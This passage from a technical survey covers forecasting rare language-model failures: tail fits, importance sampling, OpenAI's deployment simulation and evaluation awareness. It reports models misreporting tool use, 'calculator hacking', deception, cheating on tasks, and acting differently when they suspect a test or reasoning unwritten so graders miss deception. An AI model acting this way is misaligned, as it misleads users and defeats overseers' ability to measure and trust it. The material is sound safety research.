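A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks the part of each adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk score.

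One test used a game in which a small Qwen3 model has a secret password and instructions never to reveal it. Most of the prompts were moderately hard attacks, and about 0.3% were much stronger ones found by automated search. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of the strong attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On new passwords, the training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60, so the typical forecast was off by a factor of less than two instead of 57. Ordinary training to keep the password secret reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six.

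Both kinds of training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. A leak that unlikely will never happen in deployment, so forecasting it accurately has little practical value. A gentler version of the method is more relevant because it changes the model much less and leaves more of the original risk. It reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts, so the typical error, measured in orders of magnitude, roughly halved. The forecast improved for every new password and for 33 of 40 new sets of WildChat prompts.

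In another experiment, an agent had to cross a grid that occasionally contained many traps. Training for predictability reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14, about as much as ordinary training at the task, which reduced it by a factor of 15. After a simple correction to the forecasts, fitted on the training sets, the reductions were a factor of 52 for predictability training and 26 for ordinary training.

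Training against a risk score can lower the score without improving the model. In Schwarzer and Niekum's first runs on WildChat prompts, all twelve trained models became easier to forecast, but their replies had collapsed, and most of those sampled consisted of asterisks, so they don't count those runs as evidence for the method. They also worried that models in the password game might learn to leak the password later in the reply, since the score covered only the first token. To check, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of several versions of a larger Qwen3 model. The original leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained versions never did.

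This training needs large sets of prompts that already include dangerous ones. It can therefore prepare a model for new examples of a known problem, but there is no evidence that it helps with an unknown one. The largest language model trained in these experiments had eight billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have.

### Choosing a tail and checking it

A straight line on this plot means that the scores have an exponential tail. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, provides a wider family of tails that includes this one. Above a high threshold u, the share of queries scoring more than ψ is proportional to

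(1 + ξ(ψ − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. The tail is exponential in the limit as ξ approaches zero. A positive ξ gives a power law, and a negative ξ means that the scores have an upper limit.

Jones and colleagues assume ξ = 0. They argue partly by analogy with training, where a model's average loss falls as a power of the compute used, much as searching through more queries finds worse ones. The better argument is that many of the tails they measured looked straight. Theory alone doesn't guarantee a straight tail, because the maximum of many normal variables also approaches the limiting form for ξ = 0, yet the tail of a normal distribution remains curved on this plot, so a line fitted to its top few points will be too high further out.

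The table shows four tails that pass through the two points from the worked example, where the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁸ for one query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for one in 1,000.

| | Upper limit (ξ = −0.25) | Normal scores | Straight line (ξ = 0) | Power law (ξ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest query in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 7% |
| Riskiest query in 100,000 | 0.7% | 4% | 10% | 74% |
| Riskiest query in a million | 1.2% | 13% | 32% | 99% |
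| Expected failures in a million uses | 0.9 | 3 | 6 | 36 |

The expected number of failures varies 40-fold between tails that match at the riskiest 1% and 0.1% of queries, and ten scores are too few to tell which tail is right. When the true value of ξ is zero, which corresponds to a straight line, the standard error of an estimate from k scores is about 1/√k. That is 0.32 for ten scores, so −0.25 and 0.25 are both within one standard error of zero. With 200 scores in the tail, the standard error would be about 0.07.

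Small differences in the tail matter even more for the behaviour frequency. If the tail follows the straight line, one query in a million has an elicitation probability above 32%, but if the scores are normal, only one in 27 million does. This helps explain why the lognormal fit did so much worse at forecasting the behaviour frequency than at forecasting the riskiest prompt.

The method of Jones and colleagues uses one fitted line and doesn't include uncertainty about its slope or shape. A hierarchical model would average over the possible tails. If the four tails in the table are equally likely, the expected number of failures in a million uses is about 11, nearly twice the straight-line figure, and the power law accounts for almost 80% of it. Although the tail describes differences between queries, the same true tail applies to all uses, so uncertainty about the tail is shared-rate uncertainty.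 The chance of no failures is 12%, compared with about 1 in 80,000 if the failure rate were known to equal the average. Averaging therefore raises both the expected number of failures and the chance of none relative to the straight-line forecast.

A developer can check for curvature by fitting the line to different numbers of scores, such as the top 10, 50 and 200. If the forecasts keep drifting in one direction by more than the known bias explains, the tail is probably not straight. The developer can also forecast the worst of 10,000 test queries from 1,000 of them and compare the forecast with the measured result.

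A forecast that passes such a check at one scale may fail at the next. Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts of the probability that a model's reply to a WildChat prompt would begin with a harmful word, using deployments ten times as large as the tests. On average, the forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and far too high with 25,000. Three of the four main risk scores they examined seemed to flatten towards an upper limit beyond the range of the test.

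Neither check can detect a dangerous kind of query that is missing from the whole test set, and fitting a more flexible tail doesn't help either. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to track the highest elicitation probability after release. A query far above the line would suggest a kind of failure that testing missed, but by then a user would already have sent it.

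## Experiments on measuring very low failure rates

Measuring a rare failure rate by counting failures takes many answers. If a model fails on a fixed prompt once in 10,000 answers, there is a 95% chance that 500 answers will contain no failures, in which case the rule of three gives only an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate. Measuring the rate to within about 10% would take a million answers. Importance sampling can do it with a few hundred by drawing answers from an altered model that fails often, then correcting for the difference between the two models.

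### How importance sampling works

Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives the answer x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model gives it. Statisticians call the altered model the proposal. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. After drawing N answers from the proposal, the estimated failure rate is

(1/N) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Each answer has weight p/q, so a failure that the proposal produces a thousand times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. Averaged over many repetitions, the estimate equals the true rate, as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original can. Anyone with access to the models' token probabilities can easily calculate p and q, but usually only the developer or users of an open model have that access.

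Suppose a model fails in two ways, A and B, each with a probability of 5 in 100,000. The table shows two possible proposals.

| | Original model | Balanced proposal | Lopsided proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 5 in 100,000 | 30% | 40% |
| Probability of B | 5 in 100,000 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Weight of each A | | 1/6,000 | 1/8,000 |
| Weight of each B | | 1/2,000 | 1/2 |

In 500 answers, the balanced proposal will produce about 150 failures of type A and 50 of type B. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the true rate of 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 7% of the rate. Direct counting would need about two million answers to match that precision.

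The lopsided proposal fails just as often, but there is a 95% chance that its 500 answers will include no type B failure. In that case the estimate is about 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. It also looks precise, because the roughly 200 failures all have the same weight and the calculated standard error is only about 5%. If one type B failure appears, it outweighs all the others together and raises the estimate to about ten times the true rate.

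Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split this error into two parts. Relative to the square of the true rate, the variance of the estimate is

(1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where r is the proposal's failure rate and D measures how unevenly it amplifies different failures. D is zero if the proposal multiplies the probability of every failure by the same factor. Both proposals in the example have an r of about 0.4, so the first term is 1.5 for each. The second term is 0.8 for the balanced proposal and about 2,500 for the lopsided one.

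Long answers make uneven weights more likely, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the proposal makes each token of a 50-token failure 10% less likely than the original does, that failure has a weight of about 190.

### From rare inputs to rare answers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center studied transformers with one, two or four layers. These models always gave the same answer to the same input, so only the input was random. Wu and Hilton used eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal characters or English words, and asked how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true rates, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000.

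Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling changed the distribution of inputs so that tokens pushing the model towards the target became more common. It generally did better than the other approach, which extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead fixed the query and estimated how often a model's randomly sampled answers would be harmful. They tested five open chat models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Their proposal distribution was an altered copy of each model, which they could blend with the original to keep the importance weights from becoming extreme. They used a tenth of the queries to search automatically for the settings expected to give the least variable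 estimates.

Estimates from 1,000 answers mostly agreed with direct counts from 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling, and it could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in response to harmless questions, and the reduction in answers needed was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

The direct counts are a weak check for low failure rates. One failure in 10,000 answers is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, and the comparison left out queries with no failures. Some reported estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm.

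### Methods for rarer failures

Angell and colleagues needed examples of the target behaviour to build and tune their proposal, and such examples are hard to find when failures are very rare. Yang and colleagues' method, iterative unalignment, avoids this problem by training the proposal on a smoother measure of progress towards the failure. A second term in the training objective penalises departures from the original model, and the penalty grows when the importance weights become too uneven.

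They tested it on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2, mostly on harmless events such as a particular token appearing in the output. They could calculate the true rate of such an event from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for it to happen, so they could check estimates down to one in a billion. For 50-token outputs from GPT-2 and events rarer than 1 in 10 million, about 1,100 samples were enough to come within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time, compared with about 92 million for direct sampling. With the training of the proposal included, the method was about 950 times more efficient than direct sampling.

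The method saved much less computation on more complicated events. When three particular tokens had to appear in any order, it used one-eleventh as much computation as direct sampling for an event with a rate of about 1 in 270,000, but nearly twice as much for one with a rate of 1 in 12,000. Applying the method to a real failure also requires a suitable measure of progress towards that failure. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command, a necessary step that is easier to measure than the whole sequence.

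*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated another approach on a small story-writing model. The method repeatedly rewrites the end of an answer and favours versions closer to the rare event. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates failure rates without altering the model. The method generates many answers at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to become failures. It copies answers in sparse groups and drops some from crowded groups, while keeping each group's total weight the same. If it copies an unfinished answer of weight 1/1,000 into ten, each copy has a weight of 1/10,000. The estimated failure rate is the total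 weight of the finished answers that fail.

On a small model that wrote toxic stories at a rate of 1.24 in 100,000, the best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping stories by their toxicity so far was less than half as efficient as direct sampling, because early sentences do little to predict how a story will end. The average of 40 runs of the best version was within 4% of the reference rate, but the standard deviation of single runs was about 1.5 times the estimate. The reference rate comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million, so its standard error is about 28%.

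The method's clearer advantage is that its samples stay useful if the definition of failure changes. In one test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true failure rate from 4 to 29 in 100,000. The weighted ensembles' new estimates were off by 1% to 14%. Estimates from proposals built for the original definition were about 60% too low, because those proposals rarely produced the milder stories that now counted as failures.

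### Measuring what fine-tuning removed

Developers often fine-tune a model to make a failure rarer and then want to know how rare it has become. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compares the model's token probabilities before and after fine-tuning, and uses the difference to create versions of the model in which the failure is common. It then measures the failure rate in one of these versions and extrapolates to estimate the rate in the fine-tuned model.

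If α is the distance from the original model along this path and s is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate at the measured point α*, the forecast at another point β is

P(β) = P(α*) · e^(s(β − α*)).

The slope comes from the same batch of answers, by averaging how quickly the probability of each sampled failure changes along the path. In one example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed in a version 5.5 steps from the fine-tuned model. If each step back toward the fine-tuned model divided the failure rate by 4.5, that model's rate would be about 3 in 100,000. A 10% error in the slope would change this estimate by a factor of 2.3.

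Reichherzer and colleagues tested this on versions of Qwen3 8B that sometimes write insecure code. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct counts, including some for rates of a few in 100,000. Each batch needed 1,024 graded answers, plus a few thousand ungraded ones to choose where to measure. Direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of answers.

They also applied importance sampling to the same batches and found that the lopsided proposal is a realistic problem. In one task, none of the failing programs in the direct count appeared among the amplified failures. The importance sampling estimate was 77 times too low, and even the upper end of its 95% interval was 50 times too low. In another task with the same problem, a single rare failure made the estimate 11 times too high. Extrapolation was within about 30% in both tasks. Where the amplified model reproduced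 nearly all the failures, importance sampling was usually more accurate than extrapolation, which gave one estimate that was five times too high. A developer who computes both estimates can treat a large disagreement as a warning, although agreement doesn't prove that the batch contains every type of failure.

### Failures that cluster in certain inputs

Five-nines evaluation tests whether a model succeeds 99.999% of the time, again using importance sampling on inputs. On school maths problems generated from templates, a small share of the possible inputs causes most of a model's failures. In tests on three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a sampler that learned to concentrate on those inputs needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. The method would reduce the number of runs very little if failures were scattered at random. The tests also found that models with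 nearly the same benchmark accuracy had substantially different failure rates.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) divides one rare event into several more common ones, a method for models that outsiders can only query. Suppose 10% of prompts produce an answer above some length, 10% of those exceed a greater length, and so on. Four stages give a rate of 1 in 10,000, and each stage is common enough to measure. The paper studies runaway length and repetition in ten open models, and runaway length in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts come from an artificial distribution based on another model's vocabulary, so the paper doesn't present its results as rates in deployment.

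The table compares the methods whose estimates researchers checked against separately measured rates.

| Method | Models | Lowest rate checked | Saving over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Transformers with 1 to 4 layers | 1 in a billion | All targets too rare to count on the same budget |
| Angell and colleagues | Five open chat models | 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer answers |
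| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 | 1 in a billion | Over 800 times less computation for GPT-2 events rarer than 1 in 10 million |
| Liu and colleagues | TinyStories-33M | 1 in 81,000 | About 2 times fewer samples |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | A few in 100,000 | About 1,000 graded answers instead of up to hundreds of thousands |

Researchers have checked the lowest rates only for small models and the appearance of particular tokens. For toxic stories, harmful answers and insecure code, they have checked rates only down to between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Lower rates are hard to check because confirming a one-in-a-billion rate to within 10% by direct counting would take about 100 billion answers.

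### Scoring when underestimates cost more

A developer who underestimates a failure rate tenfold may release a dangerous model, whereas a tenfold overestimate may only cause a delay. Squared error, a common way to score estimates, penalizes the overestimate more. If the error is measured relative to the true rate, an estimate ten times too high has a squared error of 81, while even an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 1.

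Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalises underestimates more, but it is infinite when the estimate is zero. To avoid this, they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite. For a true rate p and an estimate e, it is

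p^(α − 2) · ∫ (t − p) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = e.

A larger α penalises underestimates more heavily, and the small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front gives equal proportional errors about the same loss at every true rate. The scores in the table use an ε of 1% of the true rate.

| Loss | Estimate of zero | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
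|---|---|---|---|
| Relative squared error | 1 | 0.8 | 81 |
| Error in powers of ten | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| Itakura–Saito | infinite | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| New loss, α = 1.5 | 16 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| New loss, α = 2 | 95 | 6.0 | 1.4 |

The loss used to score estimates can change which method looks best. Parulekar and Liu compared their method, which searches through a model's internal states in stages, with Wu and Hilton's methods on the same small transformers. Parulekar and Liu's method was usually best when the loss penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method did best because it tended to overestimate. The importance-sampling methods often found no failing input for the rarest targets and returned an estimate of zero.

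If a forecaster is unsure of the true rate, the estimate that minimises the expected value of the integral is the mean of the possible rates. This holds for any value of α, so a heavier penalty for underestimates is no reason to inflate an honest estimate. If forecasts are instead scored by their average error in powers of ten, the best estimate is the median. The mean can be many times the median when a rate is very uncertain, so the scoring rule affects what a forecaster should report.

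### What a measured rate leaves uncertain

Overall failure rates depend on each input's share of use, P(x), and its elicitation probability, p(x). Importance sampling on answers measures p(x) for one input at a time, so it could help distinguish a request that succeeds once in ten million attempts from one that never succeeds. The experiments with 10,000 direct attempts could not make this distinction. Methods that sample inputs measure the overall failure rate, but only for the input distribution the researcher chose.

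A measured failure rate may not hold after even a small change in wording. Angell and colleagues asked another model to paraphrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated failure rate was about one in a million, but 19% for the most dangerous paraphrase. Developers can use rates measured on many queries in the tail forecasts described earlier, but however precisely they measure those rates, the forecasts still miss any dangerous kind of query that is absent from the set.

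Importance sampling also reproduces the grader's mistakes. False alarms can outnumber real failures however large the sample, and the estimate leaves out any harm the grader can't recognise. Angell and colleagues note that a capable misaligned system might produce harmful outputs that evade detection. A new system prompt, tool or model version changes the failure rate, so the developer would have to repeat the measurement.

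### Estimating a risk without finding a failure

Wu and Hilton argue for a different approach partly because failing inputs are hard to find. Importance sampling over inputs must find some that cause the failure, so it is at least as hard as the search in adversarial training, where developers look for such inputs and train the model on them. If a model fails only on inputs that this search can't find, importance sampling will probably give an estimate of zero.

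They therefore tried to estimate the risk from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Their main method splits the model's final internal state into two parts and treats them as independent. Suppose a failure requires an unusual value of each part, and each value occurs in one input in 10,000. A sample of 65,536 inputs would contain about six or seven examples of each value, but almost certainly no input with both. Multiplying the two rates still gives an estimate of one in 100 million. In effect, the method pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

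The method's weakness is that it assumes the two unusual values occur independently. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be 10,000 times higher than the estimate, and if they never did, it would be zero. On the small transformers, Parulekar and Liu found that the method overestimated most for the rarest targets.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in estimating failure probabilities from a model's internal activity, even though importance sampling had been more accurate. A developer could train a model to reduce its estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because the estimate depends on failures the search has found. Training against an estimate from internal activity could, in principle, reduce a risk before anyone had seen an example of it. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Wu and colleagues that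 estimates such probabilities without sampling and can be more accurate than sampling, but it was tested on networks with random weights, not trained language models.

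## Predicted and observed failure rates in deployed systems

A model's failure rate after release may differ from even a precise measurement made before release, and only someone with access to real conversations can check. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT and then measured how often they did. Their method, deployment simulation, replays old conversations with the new model.

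### Replaying old conversations

The method starts with a random sample of users' messages to the current model. The researchers delete everything after each sampled message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders with fixed instructions count the known kinds. The forecast is the share of replies that fail. After release, the same graders count failures in real conversations. A grader that misses half of all failures will do so in both counts, so a forecast can match the observed rate even when both are too low.

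The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data. The study excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe ordinary chat. It tracked 20 behaviours, including 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and several kinds of deception, such as a model claiming to have finished a task when it hadn't.

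The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest test because the researchers registered them before looking at the outcomes, whereas they made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. They looked at the outcomes the next day.

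### How close the forecasts came

The table shows eight of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Misreporting what a tool did | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
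| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its use of tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The observed rate was 21 times the forecast.

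Across 60 forecasts over three releases, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88, while assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same gives 0.87.

Predicting changes is harder. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the existing tests in 7. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which became more common when the simulation had predicted a decrease. With the other behaviours included, the simulation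 was right for 84% of changes that large. For smaller changes in disallowed content, it was right in only 8 of 14 cases, which is close to chance.

The simulation's average score was slightly worse than that of a forecast that assumed unchanged rates, although the simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Without the forecast for invented facts, the simulation would have had the better average. The registered scoring rule gives much more weight to common behaviours, so a developer mainly worried about rare, severe failures would learn little from the score.

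The advantage over the existing tests is also less certain than it first appeared. On the forecasts registered in April, a lead as large as the simulation's would have arisen by chance only 0.6% of the time. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes in the comparison data, both of which had favoured their method. Correcting the existing tests' forecasts raised that figure to 4.7%, and the researchers say this result shouldn't count as confirmation.

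### The spread of the errors

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts. The size of the largest errors matters more for tail risk than the median does. The GPT-5.4 results allow a rough estimate of how much of the error came from the limited sample.

The forecasts drew on about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2. If each supplied one reply, the forecast for invented facts came from about 250 failures, and sampling error would give a 95% range of roughly 112 to 144 per 100,000. The observed rate was 322. The forecast for calculator hacking came from about three failures, which gives a range of 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000, and the observed rate was eight times the top of that range. In at least eight of the 20 categories, the gap between forecast and outcome was too large for sampling error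 to explain. We would expect about one such gap if sampling were the only source of error.

On a logarithmic scale, the average squared error of the predictions was about nine times what sampling error alone would produce, or four times excluding calculator hacking. The root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was a factor of 2.4 including calculator hacking. Replaying a hundred times as many conversations would have reduced it only to about 2.3.

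A forecaster can use these errors as a mixing distribution by dividing each observed rate by its forecast and treating the 20 ratios as equally likely multipliers for the next forecast. Their median is 1.2, but their mean is 2.4, and calculator hacking alone accounts for more than 40% of that mean. If the simulation predicts one failure per 100,000 uses and a million uses follow, the forecast taken at face value implies an expected ten failures and, as in the coin example, practically no chance of 50 or more. Averaging over the multipliers raises the expected number to 24 and the chance of 50 or more to about 5%.

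Nearly all of that 5% comes from a single bad forecast. One miss in 20 is compatible with a true frequency from about 0.1% to 25%, so the tail of this distribution is poorly known. The errors were also larger when forecasts were too low. Three observed rates were more than three times the forecast, while no forecast was more than about 1.5 times the observed rate. A symmetric margin of error would therefore have been too narrow above the forecast and too wide below it.

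A smooth distribution fitted to the other 19 errors would have made a miss as bad as calculator hacking seem very unlikely. Those errors have a standard deviation of about a factor of 1.7. If errors followed a lognormal distribution with exactly that spread, such a miss would occur about once in 40 million forecasts. Averaging over the uncertainty about the mean and spread gives a Student's t distribution and raises the chance to about 1 in 42,000, which is still too low for ordinary error to be a convincing explanation. Calculator hacking more likely had a different cause from most of the errors, and the researchers' own analysis supports this.

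### Imperfect simulations and changing traffic

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages that users had sent to it. The model and the traffic were the same as in deployment, so any remaining difference from the observed rates had to come from the simulation itself or from chance. Comparing this run with the original forecast showed the effect of using older conversations.

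The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. A perfect simulation would have reduced the worst error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the production system, and they have since changed this. If they are right, future forecasts should have fewer very large errors, but this still needs to be checked on new releases. Simulation errors can also cancel the remaining errors, so fixing one kind may make some forecasts worse.

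Older conversations mattered less here partly because people used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in similar ways. The researchers warn against assuming the same for a model with substantially new abilities or tools. In July 2026 OpenAI described pausing internal use of a new long-running model after a series of incidents. It then built tests from the observed failures and argued that tests should match the kinds of task and run lengths found in real use.

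Observed failure rates changed from week to week even while the same model was in use. For the typical behaviour, these weekly changes were larger than the differences between one model and the next, though the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also updated its standing instructions to the models during these periods, so changes in what users asked can't explain all of the weekly variation. A developer forecasting next month's failures has to allow for this variation as well as for uncertainty about the average rate. The researchers think that sampling only the most recent conversations would have improved their forecasts.

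Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other software that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another model simulate the response to each action, and tested the method on about 120,000 runs of a coding agent used inside OpenAI. A model used to tell real runs from simulated ones was fooled only 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

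Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so the team also made predictions from 100,000 public ones from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Using WildChat, the team correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often 64% of the time, which is better than guessing but weak support for a decision about a particular model.

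### Failures too rare to replay

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI puts the practical detection limit of these experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. Importance sampling could lower this limit, but it wouldn't reveal a failure that old conversations never trigger.

The limit for discovering a new kind of failure is higher than the limit for counting a known one. The researchers assumed that their audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 real conversations. A behaviour with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten new behaviours at least this common, the chance of missing one or more of them would be at most 5%.

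The audit found no new behaviours in GPT-5.4's conversations. In a retrospective test on GPT-5.1, it would have found calculator hacking before release. This is the only example of a new behaviour that the method could have caught, and it was fairly common. The 5% figure depends on the assumption that the audit detects every behaviour that occurs ten times, which is therefore almost untested.

### When a model recognises the test

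Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked it to classify each as a test or real use.

| Source of the run | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 27% |
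| Tests for exploiting flawed scoring | 100% | 1.2% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | none |

The middle column measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked. The model relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The last column shows that it usually didn't bring up the possibility of a test unprompted.

Newer models much more often raise the possibility that they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026). A model can consider the possibility without believing it or acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*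 (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audits, which looked at the model's internal activity as well as its words. A judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

The effect can go in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice gave models a task with an obvious way to cheat. A line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very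 tentative.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real tasks, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model what the test measured changed the results significantly, but telling it only that it was in a test did not. Naming the wrong objective moved the results in the opposite direction from naming the right one. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. So a model may fail a safety test because it misunderstood the test's purpose, in which case the measured failure rate would be too high.

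Running more tests doesn't solve this problem. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model thinks it is being tested, p₁ its failure rate in those runs, and p₀ its rate in the others. Then

test failure rate = a · p₁ + (1 − a) · p₀.

Suppose the model recognises 96% of tests and never fails in those, but otherwise fails once in 1,000 uses. Its failure rate is 4 per 100,000 in tests and, if it never suspects a test in deployment, 100 per 100,000 there. A million test runs would produce about 40 failures and a 95% range of roughly 3 to 5 per 100,000. Ten million would narrow the range to between 3.6 and 4.4, but the estimate would still be 25 times too low. If the model recognised every test, no number of runs would provide any information about p₀, its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test.

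Excluding runs in which the model mentions a test doesn't reliably correct for test recognition, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The remaining runs may also be unusually easy or realistic.

A hierarchical model can include the ratio of deployment failure rate to test failure rate as another unknown, with its own distribution. That distribution can only be estimated by comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and more test runs won't narrow it. Each AI model in such a comparison provides one ratio for each behaviour. The results for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggest that the ratio can change a lot between versions, so past ratios may be of little use in predicting a new model's. The same ratio applies to every use, so uncertainty about it is a form of shared-rate uncertainty.

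Measurements in deployment can also become less reliable. OpenAI's graders for deception read the model's written reasoning, so they have less evidence when a model reasons without writing it down. 凤凰网科技 reports that, in AISI's tests without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved only problems that would take at most six. A drop in the measured deception rate could therefore mean that a model deceives less or that graders detect less of its deception.

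### Driverless cars

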